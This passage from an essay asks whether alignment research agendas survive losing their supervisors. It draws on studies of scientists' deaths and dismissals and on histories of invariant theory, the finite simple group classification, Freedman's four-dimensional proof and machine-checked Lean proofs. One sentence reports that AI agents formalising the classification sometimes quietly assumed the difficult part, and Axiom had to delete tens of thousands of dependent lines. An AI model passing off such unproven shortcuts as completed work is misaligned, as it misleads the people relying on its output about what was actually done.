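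Azoulay and colleagues also found that intellectual, social and resource barriers all discouraged entry, and that outsiders entered only subfields that were less hostile to foreign ideas. Such barriers could outlast the star and keep newcomers from replacing them, since former collaborators may still review each other's papers and grants, and a subfield with specialised concepts takes a long time to learn.

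### What should carry over to alignment

Losing a senior researcher should also harm close collaborators in alignment, and the harm may be greater in a small agenda. A life scientist who lost a coauthor could usually find others, and about 55% of the coauthors had already led at least one major project funded by the National Institutes of Health. A theorist who loses one of an agenda's five supervisors has four possible replacements, some of whom may work on different problems. In the life sciences, output fell only after a delay. MIRI's team lost its host in June 2024, so the full effect of a comparable loss might only just be starting to show by late 2026. But Garrabrant, Demski and their colleagues were alive and still talking to one another, so their collaborators had not lost access to their ideas.

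Waldinger's results for students probably apply to alignment too. German students could change universities, and the average student did so about once, yet the dismissals still harmed them. Someone learning agent foundations has far fewer places to go. But a supervisor who loses an employer today can continue to teach by video call, as Kosoy planned to do with her trainees, and Demski took on fellows after leaving MIRI. The closest parallel to a dismissed German professor is therefore a supervisor who takes a job that leaves no time for teaching, rather than one who loses a salary.

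Losing local colleagues could harm established alignment researchers more than it harmed the German professors, who apparently had networks that extended well beyond their departments. In agent foundations, most of a researcher's network may work for the same organisation. Resolution's team has five members, for example, and each may depend on the other four as a German chemist depended on coauthors. If so, the finding about coauthors is more relevant to them than the finding about local colleagues.

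The arrival of newcomers is the result least likely to carry over to AI alignment. Thousands of life scientists already had a laboratory, a salary, most of the necessary skills and established journals to publish in, so moving into a neighbouring subfield might have taken little more than one new grant. A mathematician who wants to enter agent foundations may have to give up a secure post, persuade one of a few funders and learn the subject from someone with little time. The branching model showed that even a modest flow of outsiders can keep a small agenda going, but the studies of star scientists' deaths give no reason to expect such a flow where hardly any outsiders are ready to move.

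The reason for a departure also matters. Potential newcomers learn nothing from a death about whether the work is promising. If Kosoy is right about how people read MIRI's exit, that exit both removed a dominant organisation and discouraged newcomers. The agenda revived at Resolution mainly through people who had already worked on it, which is nearly the opposite of what happened in the life sciences.

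Some of the benefit might still carry over to alignment. Kosoy's reluctance to criticise MIRI while it paid her resembles the social barriers in the life sciences, and a dominant group's exit could make it easier for people with other methods to be heard. But no leader had to leave before Murfet could enter alignment, and funders can support such newcomers while senior researchers are still there to teach.

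The samples are another difficulty, because the stars were among the most successful members of large, well-funded professions. Azoulay and his coauthors expected the deaths of ordinary scientists to have much smaller effects. But an alignment supervisor may have few papers and still be irreplaceable, because nobody else knows the subject. All these studies also report average changes, usually in papers and citations. An average fall of 8% could mean that every group shrank slightly, or that most carried on as before and a few disappeared. None of the studies counted how often a lineage had no supervisors left ten or twenty years after the loss, which is the count needed to learn whether agendas survive.

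Alignment has had at least one small natural experiment, when war led Kosoy to postpone her internship programme for reasons unrelated to the merit of her agenda. But the programme had never run before, and there was no similar agenda to compare with hers. Illnesses, visa refusals and family emergencies must have interrupted other supervisors, and someone could collect these cases. Measuring a fall of 8% took 112 deaths and more than 5,000 coauthors, so a few cases in alignment could reveal only a much larger effect.

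## Histories of mathematics: theories that lost their experts

The studies of deaths and dismissals followed scientists for years, but none followed a lineage until its last supervisor had gone. Histories of mathematics can cover a century or more. A correct proof also stays correct after everyone who understood it has retired, so if people stop working on a theorem that everyone still accepts, they did not stop because they found it was wrong.

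### Did Hilbert finish invariant theory?

An invariant is a quantity that stays the same when an expression is rewritten in new variables. Replacing x with x + ty in ax² + bxy + cy², for example, changes the coefficients to a, b + 2at and c + bt + at², but b² − 4ac stays the same. In the second half of the nineteenth century, Arthur Cayley and James Joseph Sylvester in Britain and Paul Gordan in Germany calculated invariants of more and more complicated expressions. They wanted to know whether each kind of expression has a finite list of basic invariants from which all the others can be built by addition and multiplication. In 1868 Gordan proved that each kind of expression in two variables has such a list, and he gave a method for calculating it.

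David Hilbert proved in 1890 that such a list exists for any number of variables, without calculating it. Three years later he showed how to find it in principle, then moved on to number theory. The usual account is that he finished the subject by answering its main question and making the long calculations pointless.

The sociologist Charles Fisher disputed this account in *The Death of a Mathematical Theory* (1966) and in a second study a year later. Mathematicians went on publishing about invariants for decades after Hilbert's proofs, so the proofs alone cannot have ended the subject. Fisher traced the specialists country by country, checking who had research students and who held a post that allowed them to train any. He concluded that the theory died largely because its specialists left too few successors, an early version of the supervision explanation. Sylvester, for example, taught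 a group of American students at Johns Hopkins University but returned to England after seven years.

Emmy Noether's career shows why it is hard to draw conclusions from such a record. She took her doctorate under Gordan in 1907, seventeen years after Hilbert's first proof, with a dissertation that listed more than 300 forms for a single kind of expression. So the subject still had a supervisor and an extraordinarily able student. But she then took up Hilbert's abstract approach, became one of the founders of modern algebra and later spoke of her dissertation with contempt. Gordan lost a possible successor because she found other methods better, as the merit explanation would predict.

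A theory can also run short of students because leading mathematicians consider it finished. Able students then avoid it, and departments don't appoint people to teach it. Hilbert's proofs could therefore have caused the shortage that Fisher found, though more slowly than the usual account suggests. Fisher's evidence refutes the idea that a theorem ended the subject immediately, but it cannot show that more posts would have kept it going.

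Another objection is that the theory was later revived. David Mumford's *Geometric Invariant Theory* appeared in 1965, a year before Fisher's first study. Mumford, an expert in another subject, wanted to construct spaces in which each point represents a whole geometric object, such as a curve, and he found ideas he could use in Hilbert's paper of 1893. According to the branching model of succession, an outsider cannot revive a theory from a paper more than seventy years old. However, Mumford brought his own questions and methods, so in the terms used for the life sciences, the field recovered without Gordan's lineage.

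### Four ageing experts and an enormous theorem

A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 ways to turn a cube that leave it looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification of finite simple groups is the theorem that every such group either belongs to a known infinite family or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

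Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in 1983 that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was complete. But one case still had a gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed two decades later in a two-volume work. Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon then repaired another case that everyone had overlooked (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *FormaTheoria*). Most mathematicians who used the theorem had to take it on trust. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker (2026) are studying the role of trust and consensus in this collaboration between generations, which they think may be the first of its kind in mathematics.

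By 2015 Aschbacher was 71, Richard Lyons 70, Smith 67 and Solomon 66. Scientific American reported that year that the four might be the only people alive who understood the proof. "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget," Smith said. Even Solomon, who had studied the proof his whole career, did not know whether anyone had read all of it.

The classification's success is the more likely reason for the shortage of experts, since nobody had decided that it was poor mathematics. Once the list of groups was complete, young mathematicians could use it without learning the proof, and could expect little credit for going through the proof again. So a subject can run short of experts because it has answered its question, a case that neither the supervision nor the merit explanation describes well. Agent foundations differs because its researchers have not yet settled its basic definitions.

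Some of the experts saw the danger early. In the 1980s Gorenstein and Lyons began writing a second, more orderly version of the proof, and Solomon soon joined them, according to the mathematics magazine Plus. Gorenstein died in 1992, but the others continued, and Inna Capdeboscq, a younger group theorist, coauthored the later volumes. Ten volumes had appeared by 2023, but Nie and colleagues still described the project in August 2026 as a major undertaking. It has lasted about forty years, longer than most research careers, so experts who start writing everything down near retirement may need successors just to finish.

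The second version was still unfinished when, in October 2026, the company Axiom completed a proof of the whole classification in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. They followed the original proof, as Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

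The agents found 34 notable problems, along with many misprints and missing conditions. The most serious was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which lets mathematicians identify a group's type from a feature of one of its parts. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but that Walter's proof depended on a false statement. Walter had assumed that a certain operation on the groups in one family always leads to another group in that family. The agents found that it can lead from the group PSL₂(49) to the group PSL₂(7), which he had excluded. The experts had relied on this argument for forty years, so even their understanding of the proof was imperfect.

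To close the gap, Axiom consulted Lyons and Solomon, who by then were about 81 and 77. A theory Solomon published in 1976 supplied the key idea for a new route, and the agents used it to prove a new result about groups. This account comes from *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The report adds that Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter route through the original literature that doesn't need the new result. They might have found it without the two experts, though perhaps not within 24 days.

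### A proof that few could learn from the page

Michael Freedman's 1981 proof of the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is much shorter, but for decades it was harder to learn. Freedman showed that any four-dimensional space resembling a sphere in a certain loose sense is equivalent to a sphere in a much stricter sense.

Surfaces that cross inside such a space are hard to separate. If each crossing counts as +1 or −1 depending on its direction, the total is always zero, but two surfaces may still cross twice, once in each direction. Freedman had to prove that one can push them apart until they don't cross. In higher dimensions, mathematicians slide one surface off the other along a flat disc that joins the two crossings. In four dimensions the disc may cross itself, which blocks the slide. Andrew Casson had proposed using a second disc to remove the first disc's crossings, a third to remove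 the second's, and so on forever. Freedman built almost all of this infinite tower of discs and almost all of an ordinary disc from the same pieces, then proved that the parts he could not match made no difference, so the tower could take the place of the disc.

Quanta Magazine's *New Math Book Rescues Landmark Topology Proof* (2021) describes how Freedman's proof spread. In August 1981 Freedman presented it over two evenings to about ten leading mathematicians, who had a 20-page handwritten outline and were bewildered. His older colleague Robert Edwards needed two more days of conversation to see that it worked, and then helped persuade the others. When Freedman submitted the paper to a journal, the editors asked Edwards to review it. He wrote a page of notes for every page of the proof, and finally assured the editors that it was correct, although he had not had time to check everything.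 The paper published in 1982 was still essentially an outline.

Freedman turned to other work and stopped lecturing on the proof. A book that he and Frank Quinn published in 1990 assumed background that almost no reader had. Peter Teichner, who learned the proof from Freedman in the early 1990s, told Quanta Magazine that people could still learn it if they were lucky enough to be around someone who understood it, but not from the written sources. Collins found much the same with the laser builders he studied, but the problem is more surprising in mathematics, where the reader has no apparatus to adjust.

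Topologists kept using the theorem without understanding its proof, but fewer young researchers chose to work with it. Freedman found this understandable, since it is unsatisfying to work in an area whose fundamental theorem you don't understand. Eventually nobody under 40 knew the proof, and some mathematicians began to question whether it was correct. These doubts came after the shortage of teachers and partly because of it, whereas at MIRI, pessimism about the work came first.

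Few results had a better reputation than Freedman's proof, and he received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 1986. It is therefore hard to blame a poor opinion of the ideas for the decline of research that used the proof. A shortage of teachers was one cause, but Freedman's interests had changed before then. Students who would otherwise have joined him may also have been attracted by the powerful new methods that Simon Donaldson discovered in the early 1980s for studying smooth four-dimensional spaces, those with no corners.

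In 2013 Teichner asked Freedman to explain the proof again. Freedman, who was about 62, lectured for a semester by video link to 50 young mathematicians. Stefan Behrens led the work of turning the lectures into notes. In 2016 Behrens, Mark Powell and others gave further lectures based on the notes, and Powell, Arunima Ray and three other editors then organised a book. Published in 2021, it has 20 authors and nearly 500 pages, and it fixes a handful of errors in the original article. The editors wanted a motivated undergraduate to be able to learn the proof in a semester.

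The book's editors also became researchers in the subject. Ray was a graduate student when she watched the lectures. By 2021 several people involved had published new work that built on Freedman's ideas. *The 4-dimensional disc embedding theorem and dual spheres* (Powell, Ray and Teichner, 2025) constructed some spheres that were included in the statement of a theorem in the 1990 book but never constructed in the proof. A reader who used the theorem without studying its proof would have had no reason to notice that they were missing.

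This suggests that a lineage can recover if one expert is willing to spend a semester teaching and a larger group then spends eight years on the details. Nearly all the testimony comes from people involved in the rescue, who may remember the danger as greater than it was. However, one MathOverflow user wrote in 2012, before the rescue began, of never having met a mathematician who convincingly understood the proof.

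### What a machine-checked proof can preserve

The curve y² = x³ has a sharp point where x and y are both zero. We can trace the same curve by setting x = t² and y = t³ and letting t run smoothly through the numbers, which makes the sharp point the image of an ordinary point on a line. In 1964, Heisuke Hironaka proved that something similar works in any number of dimensions for shapes defined by polynomial equations over the ordinary numbers, a theorem called resolution of singularities. Singular learning theory relies on this theorem because the best parameter settings of a neural network often form a shape with such sharp points, and the theory calculates the network's learning coefficient by smoothing them out.

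In 2026 the nonprofit Resolution translated a proof of Hironaka's theorem into Lean. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, reports that a researcher first worked with AI agents on a short plan for human readers and a 112-page plan in small steps that closely followed the existing literature. An agent then directed others that worked out the mathematics, wrote the code and checked that the project was on track. The work took about a week and produced about 600,000 lines. According to Nie and colleagues, people using a similar language spent six years on one early part of the classification of finite simple groups and wrote about 150,000 lines, including libraries. Resolution's computing cost an estimated $135,000, less than the salary of one junior researcher in its philosophy programme.

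At that price, an agenda can afford to preserve its proofs. A complete formal proof also removes one of the difficulties with Freedman's paper, because Lean rejects proofs with gaps, so nobody has to rely on a reviewer's assurance. Resolution has used its library to extend parts of singular learning theory, but it employs people who know the theory well and could decide which parts to extend. The project therefore shows that a formal record can help experts, but not whether it can replace them.

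A harder test began in December 2026, when Bhatt and Kollár (2026), in *Resolutions*, posted a Lean proof of versions of the theorem for other number systems, in which Hironaka's methods fail. The code is about 4.5 million lines long and took their computer several days to check. It came from someone who wishes to remain anonymous, and the two mathematicians claim no part in the results. They included explanations of some of the results, written by a language model from the code, but had only glanced at these explanations and do not guarantee them. Unlike Freedman's proof, which had experts but no adequate text, this proof is completely written out but has no expert whom anyone can ask. It is too early to know whether mathematicians will learn from it how to prove further theorems, but if they do, that will be good evidence that a formal record can produce experts where none are available.

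Formal records do not preserve everything that an expert knows. Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but somebody still has to check that the statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of stating Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. The obvious version is false in Lean because the natural numbers there include zero, and a, b and c can all be zero. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement. Checking the statement of the classification is a larger job, since the definitions it needs take up about 5,600 lines. Early in the classification project, Axiom's agents also sometimes completed a task by quietly assuming the difficult part, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on such assumptions.

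Checking these lines is laborious, but the reviewer can compare them with books and articles. Axiom has organised this kind of work for an algebraic geometry textbook of about 7,500 pages. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* separates code that a person has compared with the textbook from AI-written code that no one has yet reviewed in this way, although Lean has checked the proofs in both. Agent foundations has no such textbook. Lean could easily check the theorem by Demski and his colleagues about an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance, but not whether the theorem captures what people mean when they hope an AI will trust its later self.

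Researchers also can't tell from a library of proofs which question deserves the next year's work. Axiom and Resolution both started with a famous theorem and a large literature that showed roughly how to reach it. A written record can include questions. The third part of the book on Freedman's proof describes the biggest open problems in the area, because its editors wanted readers to continue the research as well as understand the proof. But a list of problems goes out of date as people solve some and lose interest in others. Mumford found a use for Hilbert's paper because he brought a question that was not in it. If a subject had no experts left, someone from outside would have to bring such questions, or AI systems would have to become good at finding them.

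Formal proofs may still make it easier to train successors. A student can change one assumption and see at once which steps fail, or ask a model to explain a line as many times as necessary. Freedman's readers had neither option, and they needed experts partly to supply missing steps. If machines can supply those steps, the few remaining experts can spend their time teaching the judgment that the written record lacks.

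### What histories can show about cause

We cannot test whether more academic posts for invariant theorists in the 1890s would have kept their field alive, but the order of events rules out some explanations. Work on invariants continued after Hilbert, so his proofs did not end it at once. Interest in Freedman's methods faded while his theorem kept its reputation, and new research followed once there were lectures and a readable book. Since the theorem had not changed, this is the best historical evidence that a lack of teaching can hold back good work and that restoring the teaching can help. However, most of the new papers in the years just after the book were by people who had helped restore the teaching, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject from the start.

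By 2012 Freedman's proof and the classification each had a few ageing experts and hardly anyone to follow them. The shortages had different causes, since Freedman had moved on and the classifiers had reached their goal. An alignment funder who finds an agenda with three supervisors and no students therefore cannot tell from that alone what went wrong. It would help to know whether students stopped coming before or after leading researchers lost confidence, and whether the students who were taught well stayed.

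Like the case reports from alignment, histories of mathematics mostly cover subjects that left a long record. These three cases concern some of the most famous results in algebra and topology, and each attracted people who wanted to recover or preserve those results, so permanent losses are probably more common, and rescues rarer, than the cases suggest. Hindsight also distorts the record. Now that Mumford and others have found new uses for invariant theory, it seems to have deserved more students than it got.

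Reputation probably matters most after a lineage has nearly disappeared. Teichner could gather 50 young mathematicians because mathematicians agreed that Freedman had done something extraordinary, even though few could follow his proof. Axiom chose the classification because it was the most famous long proof. Agent foundations has no result that outsiders value so highly. If it lost its supervisors for reasons unrelated to its merit, people might still not try to recover it because they doubted its merit.
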